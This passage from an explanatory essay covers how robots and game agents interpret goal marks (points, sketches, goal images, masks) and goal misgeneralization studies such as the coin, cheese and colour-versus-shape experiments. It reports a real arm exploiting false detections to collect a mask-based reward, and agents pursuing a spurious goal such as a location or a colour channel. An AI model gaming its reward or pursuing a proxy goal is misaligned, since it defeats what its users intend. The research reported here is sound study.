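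In both age groups, six infants tidied the object away only for their partner, and none did so only for the other adult. The effect was consistent but came from few infants, and more than half of those tested never put the object in the basket.

Liebal and colleagues think it unlikely that the infants just associated each adult with an activity, partly because both adults were in the room whenever one of them pointed. They also cite an experiment in which 14-month-olds responded to an adult's ambiguous request by handing over an object they had shared with that adult in a special way, but not one they had only watched the adult explore alone.

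In both studies the gesture identified the same object each time, but what the infant should do with it varied. In the notation for goals, the point supplied z_g and the shared activity helped to supply R_g. A robot that responded to every circle in the same way, regardless of who drew it or what they had been doing, would miss this information.

Infants also consider their audience when they point themselves. *Pointing Behavior in Infants Reflects the Communication Partner's Attentional and Knowledge States* found that 16 infants pointed first to the object new to their partner in 66% of the trials in which they pointed. If people choose marks with a viewer in mind, the viewer can learn something from their choice.

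### Why this mark and not another

The rational speech act model turns this idea into a calculation. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) credits its standard form to Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, who published it in 2012. It has three steps:

1. A literal listener, L₀, considers only which targets a mark fits and divides its belief equally among them.
2. A speaker, S₁, wants to convey a target t and chooses a mark m in proportion to how well the literal listener would do with it. In the simplest version, S₁(m | t) ∝ L₀(t | m).
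3. A pragmatic listener, L₂, sees the mark and uses Bayes' rule to work out what the speaker probably wanted, so L₂(t | m) ∝ S₁(m | t) p(t), where p(t) is the prior probability of the target.

Suppose the owner is equally likely to want the mug or its handle. She can mark a point on the handle, which fits both, or draw a box round the whole mug, which fits only the mug.

| | Point on the handle | Box round the mug |
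|---|---|---|
| Literal listener believes "handle" | 1/2 | 0 |
| Literal listener believes "mug" | 1/2 | 1 |
| Speaker who wants the handle uses this mark | 1 | 0 |
| Speaker who wants the mug uses this mark | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener believes "handle" | 3/4 | 0 |
| Pragmatic listener believes "mug" | 1/4 | 1 |

The 1/3 comes from comparing the two marks for someone who wants the mug. The literal listener has a 1/2 chance of picking the mug if she draws a point and is certain to pick it if she draws a box, so she draws the point with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3. Someone who wants the handle always draws the point. The pragmatic listener who sees a point therefore assigns the handle a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. The point fits the mug just as well, but a person who wanted the mug would probably have drawn the box.

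*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) works through a similar example with words. A listener faces a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and hears "blue". The word fits both blue objects equally well, but the listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.6, because someone who wanted the blue circle could have said "circle".

This model compares the marks a person might have made, whereas the size principle compares the examples a teacher might have picked. The listener therefore has to know which marks were available. If the software accepts only clicks, a person who wants the mug has to use a point, and the probability of "handle" goes back to 1/2.

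The listener's interpretation also depends on effort and prior knowledge. Suppose drawing a box takes enough effort to cut its weight in the speaker's choice to a quarter. A speaker who wants the mug then points with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the listener's belief in "handle" after a point falls to 0.6. If the box is as easy as before but the speaker wants the mug nine times out of ten, that belief is 0.25.

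### Assistance games

A system also has to decide what to do with its beliefs about a person's intention. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the situation as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The human knows a parameter θ that represents what she wants, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. At each step both of them observe the state s and act, and both receive the same reward,

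R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

where aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ is the robot's. The robot learns about θ from what the human does, and a circle on a photograph would be one such action.

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot shouldn't adopt that function as its own. If it learns that a person wants coffee in the morning, it should help her get some, not want coffee itself. The method also assumes that people act as if no one were learning from them.

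In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The value of p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q. The person goes first and can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 to her, but the robot will conclude that she much prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth only 1, but the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Drawing a circle is an extreme case of such teaching, because it does nothing for the owner except inform the robot.

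The framework also explains why a robot shouldn't always act on the most probable interpretation. Suppose that the owner would mark the handle to have it glued and the mug to have it brought to her. The right action is worth 1, and bringing the mug when she wanted it mended is worth 0. Gluing the handle when she wanted to use the mug is worth −4, because she can't drink from it until the glue dries. A robot that believes "handle" at 3/4 gets an expected reward of

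- 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−4) = −0.25 for gluing it
- 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 0.25 for bringing it

so it should bring the mug.

These games are hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work mostly used small grids and about ten goals or fewer, whereas its own environment had about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that full planning is still too slow for a robot to do while it acts, and gives an exact solution for games in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. For repeated games, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods that eventually earn at least about 63% of the best joint strategy's reward. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee more unless two classes of computational problem that most experts think are different are the same.

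A more basic objection is that θ may not exist. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that being unsure which reward function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. If some of her values can't be measured on a common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin believed, no single function represents them. The owner who never considered the blue mug is a milder case. A robot could assign probabilities to "blue is fine" and "blue is wrong", but neither was true when she drew the circle.

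### When the robot misjudges the marker

The listener's calculation is only as good as its model of the person who made the mark. Suppose that 70% of the time the owner wants the mug, and that she always taps the screen instead of drawing a box, because she finds boxes fiddly. Her tap is then no evidence for the handle, whose probability should stay at 0.3. But the robot assumes that someone who wants the mug would tap only a third of the time, and calculates

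0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/3) ≈ 0.56.

If the robot acts on the target it considers more probable, it chooses the handle and is wrong 70% of the time. A literal listener that kept to the prior would choose the mug and be right 70% of the time, so reasoning about intentions has made the robot less accurate.

The robot can also misjudge how much thought a person gives to the viewer. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) describes speakers who expect their listener to reason pragmatically. In the mug example with equal priors, such a speaker knows that pointing would leave the listener only 1/4 confident that she wants the mug, so when she does want it, she points just 1/5 of the time. A listener who knows this assigns "handle" a probability of 5/6 instead of 3/4. After the same point, the probability of "handle" is therefore 1/2 if the person pointed out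 of habit, 3/4 if she had a literal viewer in mind, and 5/6 if she had a pragmatic one in mind.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a related assumption in simulation. A simulated human steered a robot round a grid to show it which areas were valuable, and the researchers varied how close to optimal the robot expected the steering to be. The robot learned nothing when it expected random movement. It also did poorly when it expected perfection, because many different preferences would have led to the same perfect route. It did best when it expected the steering to be good but imperfect. Since the simulated human was an algorithm designed around how the robot learned, real users might be harder to interpret.

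### Understanding a request without acting on it

Wilson and Sperber note that an audience has understood a communicator once they recognize what she wants them to believe, even if they don't trust her enough to believe it. Similarly, someone can understand a request without carrying it out. A thief who finds a note with a circle round the best silver may understand exactly what the owner wanted the cleaner to polish, but steal it rather than polish it.

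An assistance game closes this gap by definition, since "the robot's payoff is exactly the human's actual reward". The designers have to supply this payoff, because the robot can't acquire it by inferring θ. In a simulation, they choose θ and can calculate the reward. They can't observe a real owner's θ, so they have to train the robot on a substitute, such as demonstrations or labelled pictures, which can leave the goal ambiguous again.

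Suppose a robot contains a language model that correctly reports, "She wants the red mug, wherever it is." The arm is controlled by a separate policy that learned from demonstrations in which the target always stood left of the plate. After someone rearranges the table, the report is still right, but the arm may go to a blue mug that now stands left of the plate. On the behavioural definition of Shah and colleagues, the robot is pursuing the spot, even though part of it has identified the owner's intention. Improving the language model would not correct this. The engineers would have to train the policy on tables where the report and the old position disagree, so that only a policy that follows the report succeeds.

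## How much each kind of mark settles

How much a robot has to learn in training depends partly on how its owner marks the goal. She can show it an outcome by photographing the table as she wants it to look, whereas clicking on the mug shows it only a target. Engineers have built systems that use goal images, sketches, points, boxes and masks, which differ in how much they convey about the target and what to do with it.

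### Goal images

A goal image shows one member of S*, the set of acceptable states. The robot still needs R_g, a way to measure its progress toward that state. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, found a way to get one without asking anybody to write it:

1. The robot moves at random and records pictures from its camera.
2. A network called an encoder, e, learns to compress each picture into a short list of numbers. It trains together with a second network that has to redraw the whole picture from those numbers.
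3. The robot practises by drawing such lists at random, treating each one as a goal and trying to reach it.
4. A user supplies a photograph, and the robot tries to reach the numbers that the encoder assigns to it.

The reward is minus the distance between the encodings of the current view, s, and the goal image, g:

r(s, g) = −‖e(s) − e(g)‖

Nair and colleagues avoided comparing the pictures pixel by pixel, because two similar arrangements of objects can produce very different pixels.

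With this reward, everything the encoder keeps counts as part of the goal. Suppose it keeps one number for the mug's position and one for the tomato's. The owner photographs the table because she likes where the mug is, and the tomato happens to be in the picture. By the next day the mug has moved 3 units and the tomato 4, so the reward is −√(3² + 4²) = −5. Putting the mug back alone raises the reward to −4, while putting the tomato back alone raises it to −3. A robot with time to move only one will get more reward by moving the tomato.

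The encoder learned to keep whatever helps to redraw the picture, and nothing in that training singled out the mug. A tablecloth covers more pixels than a mug, so it may well count for more. If the encoder discards a hairline crack in the mug, the crack won't affect the robot's goal, even if the owner took the photograph to show what the mug looked like before it cracked. Nair and colleagues tried giving some of the numbers more weight than others, but equal weights worked better. The unequal weights also came from the encoder, not from what a user wanted.

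Objects outside the frame don't affect this reward. If the owner's photograph shows no tomato, the robot can do equally well by putting the tomato in the fridge or by pushing it just past the edge of the picture. Batra and colleagues suggest that the user could choose the camera angle carefully or record a video. They also suggest letting the robot explore the room in its desired state, and perhaps some rooms that are not in that state, so it can learn which differences matter.

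A photograph can also show an object for the robot to find, rather than a state for it to bring about. In early work on navigation, researchers usually took a picture from a random spot with the robot's own camera, and the robot succeeded if it reached that spot. Some of these pictures showed little except a wall. Krantz, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation*, proposed stricter criteria. The picture should show one object clearly, and it should be taken at the height and with the lens that a person giving the task would use, whatever camera the robot has.

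The researchers generated pictures of chairs, beds, toilets, couches, plants and televisions in scanned homes, from all around each object and at distances of 0.5 to 2 metres. They kept a picture only if it showed more than 70% of the object's observable surface and the object filled enough of the frame, with a higher threshold for larger objects. Chairs had an average of 178 candidate pictures each, of which 17 passed. Nearly a third of the objects in the training homes had no picture that passed.

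Krantz and colleagues also had to decide what counts as success, since a photograph of a bed could mean that the robot should go to the bed or to the place where the photographer stood. They chose the bed and counted stopping at any other bed as a failure. In a related task, where the robot receives only the word "bed", stopping at any bed counts as success. The photograph could be the same under all of these rules. A clear rule also doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn it. Their baseline policy trained for 3.5 billion steps and did well in the training homes, but succeeded in only 5.5% of attempts in new ones.

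### Sketches

A person who draws the goal can leave things out. Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *RT-Sketch*, trained a robot to work from line drawings of the finished scene. They began with about 80,000 demonstrations in which people steered the robot by remote control. Drawing a sketch for each would have taken far too long, so the researchers drew 500 by hand, each from the last frame of a demonstration, and used them to train a network that turns photographs into sketches. This network then sketched the last frame of every demonstration, and the robot's policy learned to imitate the movements that led to each sketched scene.

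The researchers tested six skills: moving one object near another, standing an object upright, knocking one over, opening a drawer, closing a drawer, and taking an object out of a drawer. For comparison, they trained a policy of the same design on goal images and tested RT-1, an earlier policy that follows written instructions. Sixty-two people watched videos of the robot and rated from 1 to 7 how well it carried out the task and how well it matched the layout. The three policies received broadly similar ratings for five of the six skills.

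The sketches had a clear advantage when the researchers added five to nine irrelevant objects to the table. The sketch policy's ratings were 1.63 times as high as the goal-image policy's for layout and 1.5 times for the task. Ratios of ratings are hard to interpret, but the sketch policy also did better on other measures. It left objects an average of 4.8 pixels from their intended positions, compared with 8.0 for the goal-image policy. It made excessive repeated attempts in 13% of trials, compared with 67% for the goal-image policy, which often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again.

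Leaving an object out of a drawing can show that it doesn't matter. Suppose the owner always draws the objects she cares about and draws each of the others one time in five. Before seeing her sketch, the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 that the tomato matters. If she draws the tomato, that probability rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.83. If she leaves it out, the probability falls to 0. With a photograph, it stays at 0.5, because the camera records the tomato whether or not she cares about it. The fourth view describes this reasoning about available marks.

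The experiment supports a slightly different explanation. Sundaresan and colleagues reused photographs and sketches from earlier trials and put the extra objects on the table afterwards, so neither kind of image seems to have shown them. The two policies therefore differed in how they responded to an object missing from the goal image. Photographs normally include everything in view, so a policy trained on them could learn to treat an extra object as a mismatch, whereas a policy trained on sketches was trained on many goals with details missing.

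Omitted details can also make a sketch ambiguous, as Sundaresan and colleagues acknowledge. If the owner's sketch has no tomato, she may not care where the tomato is, she may want it off the table, or she may have forgotten it.

The sketch policy also failed almost completely at standing objects upright. It usually moved the can or bottle to about the right place but left it on its side. The goal-image policy did much the same. RT-1 stood objects up but left them farther from the intended position. Both the sketch and the goal image showed the object upright, but the policies had learned to attend more to an object's position than to its orientation.

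Precision also depended on how people drew. The average error in moving one object near another was 3.5 pixels when they traced over the camera image and 7.2 when they drew freehand on a blank canvas beside it. Sketches did have an advantage over words when an instruction could refer to several things, such as "move apple near orange" on a table with more than one orange. In tests with ambiguous or unusually worded instructions, the sketch policy's average error was 4.5 pixels and RT-1's was 8.0.

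### Points and example boxes

A point is the easiest mark to make and the most ambiguous. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAM, a model that draws a mask when a user clicks on a picture. A click on someone's shirt could mean the shirt or the whole person. If the training examples include both, a model that gives only one answer will tend to average them. It might include the shirt with high confidence and the person's face and arms with less confidence, which is wrong on either interpretation.

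SAM therefore returns three masks for each click. During training, the algorithm compares all three with the correct mask, M*, and uses only the smallest error:

loss = min(ℓ(M₁, M*), ℓ(M₂, M*), ℓ(M₃, M*))

where ℓ measures how badly a mask fits. Since only the best of the three has to fit, the others can represent different interpretations. Mintun and colleagues chose three because nested objects are rarely more than three deep, as with a whole, a part and a part of that part.

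SAM also gives each mask a score that estimates its overlap with the correct mask. Researchers usually measure overlap by dividing the area two masks share by the total area they cover. Suppose a mug covers 1,000 pixels, 150 of them on its handle. If the user wants the handle and the software selects the whole mug, the overlap is 150/1,000, or 0.15. A high score indicates that a mask probably fits some object well, but not that the user wanted that object.

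Three masks are sometimes too few. *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) gives the example of a click on dead tissue inside a brain tumour. The user could want the dead tissue, the tumour, one hemisphere of the brain, the whole brain or the whole head. Sometimes none of the masks is right. In an example from *Task-Specific Adaptation of Segmentation Foundation Model via Prompt Learning* (2024), a user wants only the skin of a face, but the masks that cover the whole face also include the hair. SAM learned where objects usually begin and end from the masks of annotators who were free to outline anything they liked. Someone with an unusual purpose may need a boundary that few of them drew.

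All of SAM's masks are parts of the picture around the click, so none of them can mean "any mug". *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) also lets the user indicate a kind of object. The user draws a box round an example and labels it positive or negative, and the model looks for everything that matches. One positive box on a dog selects every dog in the picture. If the model also selects a wolf, the user can draw a negative box round it. Clicks still select one object, and so can a box in the model's other mode. The same box round the red mug can therefore mean that mug or every mug like it, depending on the mode the user chooses.

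The user still has to convey how broad the kind is. A positive box on the red mug could mean red mugs or mugs in general. A negative box on the blue mug would rule out mugs in general, but the user could still mean "red things". Users can also add a short phrase, such as "red apple", as long as it agrees with the boxes. Carion and colleagues warn that a user can't type "fish" and then draw a box round only the tail, because the model's behaviour is undefined when the prompts conflict.

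People may also disagree about where an object ends. Carion and colleagues mention a mirror, which may or may not include its frame. For their tests, they collected annotations from three experts and allowed more than one valid answer. *Revisit to Segment*, by Yan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), gives examples from a test with only one correct mask per question. Their system uses a language model to work out what a question refers to, then places a box and a point for a later version of SAM. In one case that it failed, its answer and the official one differed over whether the target was a handrail or the whole railing. In another, they differed over whether it was a fan's control unit or just the knob.

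Yan and colleagues think both answers may be reasonable in such cases, though they caution that these examples don't prove the annotations are wrong. Another of their examples asks which part of a person shows their role in a festival, and the official answer is the face. Most of the system's attempts included the person's large headdress. Combining the attempts by majority vote gave an overlap of 11.5%, while an answer that selected the face scored 92.6%. Yan and colleagues count this as a corrected error, but many people would probably have chosen the headdress. A system can therefore lose points in such a test because it disagrees with one annotator about what the question meant.

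### Masks

Once someone has settled on a region, a mask can show it to a robot directly. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a mask to each camera image as an extra layer, with the target's pixels switched on and all others off. The software redraws the mask at every step, so it follows the target as the camera moves. Their masks were filled-in boxes, which worked slightly better than masks shaped to the object's outline.

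In simulation, two kinds of robot arm learned to reach for 15 everyday objects, with three to five on the table at a time. In tests, the arms reached the target in 99.9% of trials on average, both with these objects and with five new ones. A mask looks much the same whether it covers a banana or an apple, so the policy could learn to move toward the marked region without learning anything about particular objects.

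Policies that received a close-up photograph of the target, or a description of it converted into numbers, learned poorly with the same amount of training as those given a mask. The mask had an advantage in this comparison because the simulator knew where the target was and redrew the mask to match, while the other policies had to find the target themselves. On a real robot, an object detector has to find the target and draw the mask. With this setup, a real arm reached familiar objects in 96% of trials and new ones in 92%.

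In the simulated trials, an arm succeeded if its gripper came within 10 centimetres of the target. A gripper that close to a mug would usually be about as close to the handle. The 99.9% figure therefore shows that the arms went to the right object, but not that they could have gone to the right part of it.

In another experiment, a simulated arm had to pick the object up. The mask didn't specify this action. The researchers specified it in the reward:

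R = −1.1 + R_reach + R_contact + R_lift + R_goal

The arm earned R_reach for bringing the masked object between its fingers. It earned 10 points when both fingers first touched the object and 0.1 for each later step in which both touched it. R_lift increased as the object approached a height of 30 centimetres, and the arm earned another 10 points when the object reached that height. With the same masks and a reward for pushing, the policy would presumably have learned to push.

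Shahriar and colleagues trained this policy 11 times from different random starting points, and nine of the policies picked up the object in more than 90% of trials. Only two of 11 reached that rate when the policy received the target's coordinates instead of a mask, along with a reward based on distance. All six objects in these trials had been targets in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether picking up objects extends to new ones, as reaching did.

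The researchers point out that a later task might require the robot to take a cup by its handle, which a box round the whole cup doesn't indicate. They add that the robot might also learn such details from the camera image. It would then have to infer the right part from what the person wants to do, which is difficult for current systems.

*Can Segmentation Models Understand the World?* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 600 pictures in which the correct region was the part of an object that someone would use. Some instructions described the part, and others gave only the person's aim, such as "I want to drink water" when a mug, a kettle and a plate are on the table. One system's average overlap with the correct region fell from 0.70 with the descriptions to 0.32 with the aims, and another's fell from 0.69 to 0.42. The systems often selected a whole object related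 to the aim. Guo and colleagues' own model did better. It describes the scene and what people might do there before it receives an instruction, then works from the aim to an object, an action and a part.

### Masks with an action attached

A designer can also let the user choose the action separately. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *ROCKET-1* for an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. At each step, the agent receives the current view, a mask and an interaction type, such as "use", "approach", "mine block" or "kill entity". By changing only the interaction type, a user can ask the agent to kill a particular sheep or just walk up to it.

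Cai and colleagues needed many examples of masks paired with actions, which they extracted automatically from recordings of people playing the game. The recordings contain 1.6 billion frames and a log of each time a player mined a block, killed an animal or used an item. In the frame just before such an event, the target is usually at the centre of the screen. The researchers had a later version of SAM outline whatever was there, then track it backwards through the preceding frames. These frames became an example of how to carry out that action on that object.

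The researchers tested the agent on 12 tasks that depend on choosing the correct object. In one, two pens hold sheep, and the agent fails if it kills a sheep in the left pen instead of the right one. When a person supplied the masks and interaction types, the agent succeeded in 95% of trials on average. An earlier agent that followed written instructions succeeded in 19%.

The labels record what players did, which can differ from what they wanted. A player may mine a block to collect the stone or to clear a path, and both recordings get the label "mine block". The difference could matter to the user once the block breaks and the agent either picks up the stone or walks on. The label "approach" depends on an even rougher rule. If a player had moved far enough, the researchers assumed that the target was whatever the player was facing at the end. A player running from a zombie toward a tree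 would therefore have counted as approaching the tree.

Someone or something has to keep updating a mask on the agent's own view as the agent moves, and the mask can't mark an object that the agent can't see. In *Steering Visuomotor Policy in Open Worlds via Cross-View Goal Alignment*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2026) describe a successor, ROCKET-2, that accepts a mask drawn once on a picture from a different viewpoint. In one demonstration, a person marked a hay bale that a house hid from the agent. The agent, which could see the house from the other side, went round it and found the bale. In another, it went to the marked tree even though a similar one stood nearby.

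To do this, the agent has to match the marked object to something in its own view. When trained only to imitate players' movements, it didn't do so reliably, and succeeded in 65% of trials on three tasks. Success rose to 71% when Cai and colleagues also trained it to predict whether the target was visible, and to 94% when they added predicting where the target's centre was in the current view. Users would have drawn the same marks in all three cases, so the difference came entirely from training.

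ROCKET-2 also shows how a mark can change from meaning one object to meaning a kind of object. In training, the marked picture always came from the same stretch of play as the agent's own view, so the target was in the agent's world. The researchers then gave the agent a marked picture of a house from a different Minecraft world, and it explored until it found a similar-looking house and went there. The agent seems to have used the surroundings to tell the two trees apart, but in the house example it had no matching surroundings to use and went by resemblance. These are single demonstrations, so it's hard to know how consistently the agent does either. Still, a user who wanted that particular house would have had no warning that the agent was looking for a substitute.

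### What training has to add

The table compares the marks on two of the questions from the circled mug example: which target the person means, and what the system should do with it.

| Mark | Which target? | What should the system do? | What designers or training added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image | Everything in view, unless a rule singles out one object | Make the scene match | How to measure a match |
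| Sketch | The objects drawn | Make the scene match roughly | How to treat objects left out |
| Point | Something that includes this spot | Not specified | Where objects and parts usually end |
| Example boxes | A kind of thing | Not specified | How broad the kind is |
| Mask | This region, usually a whole object | Not specified | The action, through the reward |
| Mask and interaction type | One object | One action from a short list | How people carry out each action |

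Marks that show an outcome tend to leave unclear which parts of it matter, while those that pick out a target tend not to specify an outcome. The mask with an interaction type does best on both points, mainly because the user makes two choices instead of one, but it works only for actions on the designers' list, which doesn't include "mend the handle".

None of these marks settles the third question, whether the goal concerns the object or its appearance. Shahriar and colleagues' work makes this especially clear, because they trained arms with the same masks and two different rewards. One reward depended on the gripper's actual distance from the object. The other depended on R′, the fraction of the camera image that the mask covered:

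R_mask = 2 / (1 + e^(−10R′)) − 1

One set of arms was rewarded for being near the object, and the other for making a marked patch, or mask, fill the camera's view. The camera was on the arm, so the mask grew as the arm approached. A mask covering 5% of the image earned a reward of about 0.24, and one covering 10% earned about 0.46. In simulation, where every mask was accurate, the two sets of arms took a similar number of steps to reach their targets. But a real arm with the mask reward and an unreliable detector learned to exploit false detections.

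## Which features trained agents take as the goal

The arm that exploited false detections had a faulty reward, but goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct. Researchers use a cue-conflict test to find out which feature an agent follows. The test separates features that always occurred together in training. For example, a tester would move the red mug away from its usual place beside the plate. The best-known cue-conflict tests use simple video games.

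### Coins, cheese and yellow lines

Langosco and colleagues used games that generate new levels automatically, so that agents couldn't succeed by memorizing a route. In one, the agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. The coin still had a slight influence, since the agents missed it a little less often than they would have missed an invisible coin that they could only hit by accident.

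When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test, and a larger share helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and in the test the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Small variations in training helped less in this game. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

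In the third test, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so position couldn't help it find the line. It then faced a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the only route to the gem led through the line. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent had generalized by colour rather than shape.

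They also checked that behaviour of this sort counts as pursuing a goal. For a path τ through a small grid, they calculated how probable it would be if the system were trying to reach some square, p_agt(τ), and how probable it would be if the system were following a fixed rule with no goal, p_dev(τ). If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

p(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

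A system that reliably went to the goal's old position scored 0.9999. One that had memorized a route and got lost when it started from a different square scored 0.07.

A system that clearly has a goal may still contain more than one candidate for it. The game agents had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. In the coin game, the critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no measurable difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor seems to have learned to go right, and the critic to assign high value to being at the wall.

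### Why "it prefers colour" was the wrong description

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a problem with the test of the line and the gem. The software shrinks each picture from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, this leaves two or three pixels for each square. The line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so an agent that went to the gem may often have had no red line to choose.

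They built a simpler version with objects that stayed visible after shrinking and a maze of 5 by 5 squares with no dead ends. Training took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. Within each experiment, the agents' training differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting values and which mazes it practises on.

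A trained agent took about four steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96. Agents heading for one object stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object in 80% of trials as a full preference for it.

The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

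The explanation lies in how computers store colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a combination of red and green. On a black background, the objects look like this in each channel:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | bright | bright | invisible |
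| Yellow gem | bright | bright | invisible |
| Red line | bright | invisible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | bright | invisible |

An agent can find a yellow line with either the red or the green channel alone. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, an agent that uses only the green channel will go to the gem, because it can't detect the red line. Given the gem and a green line, it can detect both, and the line also has the shape it was trained on. An agent that uses only the red channel can't detect the green line and goes to the gem.

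This account predicts that agents that prefer a green line to a red one will also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds. In a regression, the first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second, a correlation of about 0.75. They had expected a stronger relationship and suspected that something else was also involved.

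"It prefers colour" is therefore the wrong description of the original result. An agent that preferred yellow would also choose the yellow gem over a green line, and many didn't. Agents that used the green channel weren't weighing colour against shape when they passed the red line, because the line was missing from the information they used. Similarly, a robot that finds its red mug through the red channel might accept a white mug, because white is just as bright in that channel.

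Which channel an agent used depended on chance, but the maze backgrounds affected the odds. The original mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours weren't evenly spread across the channels. When the researchers made the backgrounds black, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Designers sometimes use this sort of influence deliberately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a maze where the cheese sits on a dish during training, and where the dish is encoded redundantly in the agent's input to encourage the agent to follow it instead of the cheese.

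Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line, which appears only in the red channel, on a black background. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. The two objects are equally bright in the red channel, so the choice of channel can't explain the split, and the researchers had no other explanation.

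They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and looked for unusual agents. Two had no preference for the white line over a yellow one, as if they ignored blue. Another was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one agent in 512 has an odd goal, someone who tests 100 agents at random has about an 82% chance of finding none with that goal. Developers therefore need to test the agent they intend to use, because another agent trained the same way may have a different goal.

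### Shape and training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young asked whether an agent's training history could predict what it would pursue in new situations. Their agents learned to reach one object in 8-by-8 mazes. Each object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring, giving 12 combinations. The researchers trained one agent on each combination, then retrained copies of all 12 on each of the eight red and black objects, producing 96 more. The main analysis covered these 108 agents. Further training arrangements, including some with an irrelevant second object in the maze, brought the total to 298.

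For the tests, Brown and Young added two new shapes and a fourth colour, green, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They tested each agent on every pair in 100 mazes and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. An agent could have preferred a cross to a ring, a ring to a diamond and a diamond to a cross. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess player's rating, and assumed that

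P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores calculated from three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were therefore mostly consistent, even for objects they had never encountered in training.

On average, shape affected these preferences more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But some agents differed greatly. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

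Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to pursue crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When two goals shared a feature, the first could interfere with learning the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It could already succeed in the second stage by going to whatever was red, so it learned less about the shape.

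Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking." An animal that already expects food when it hears a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

### Predicting a goal from training

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, called latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers in place of the agent's 4.8 million parameters. It works as follows:

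1. Describe each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and 0 everywhere else.
2. Give the object a value v = φ · Sw. Here w is a list of ten numbers that changes during training, and S is a fixed table that controls how quickly the agent learns each feature and how much learning one feature affects another.
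3. Convert the value into the probability p that the agent reaches the object, p = e^v / (1 + e^v).
4. Simulate training by changing w in small steps that increase J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).
5. For a second stage of training, start from the w that the first stage produced.
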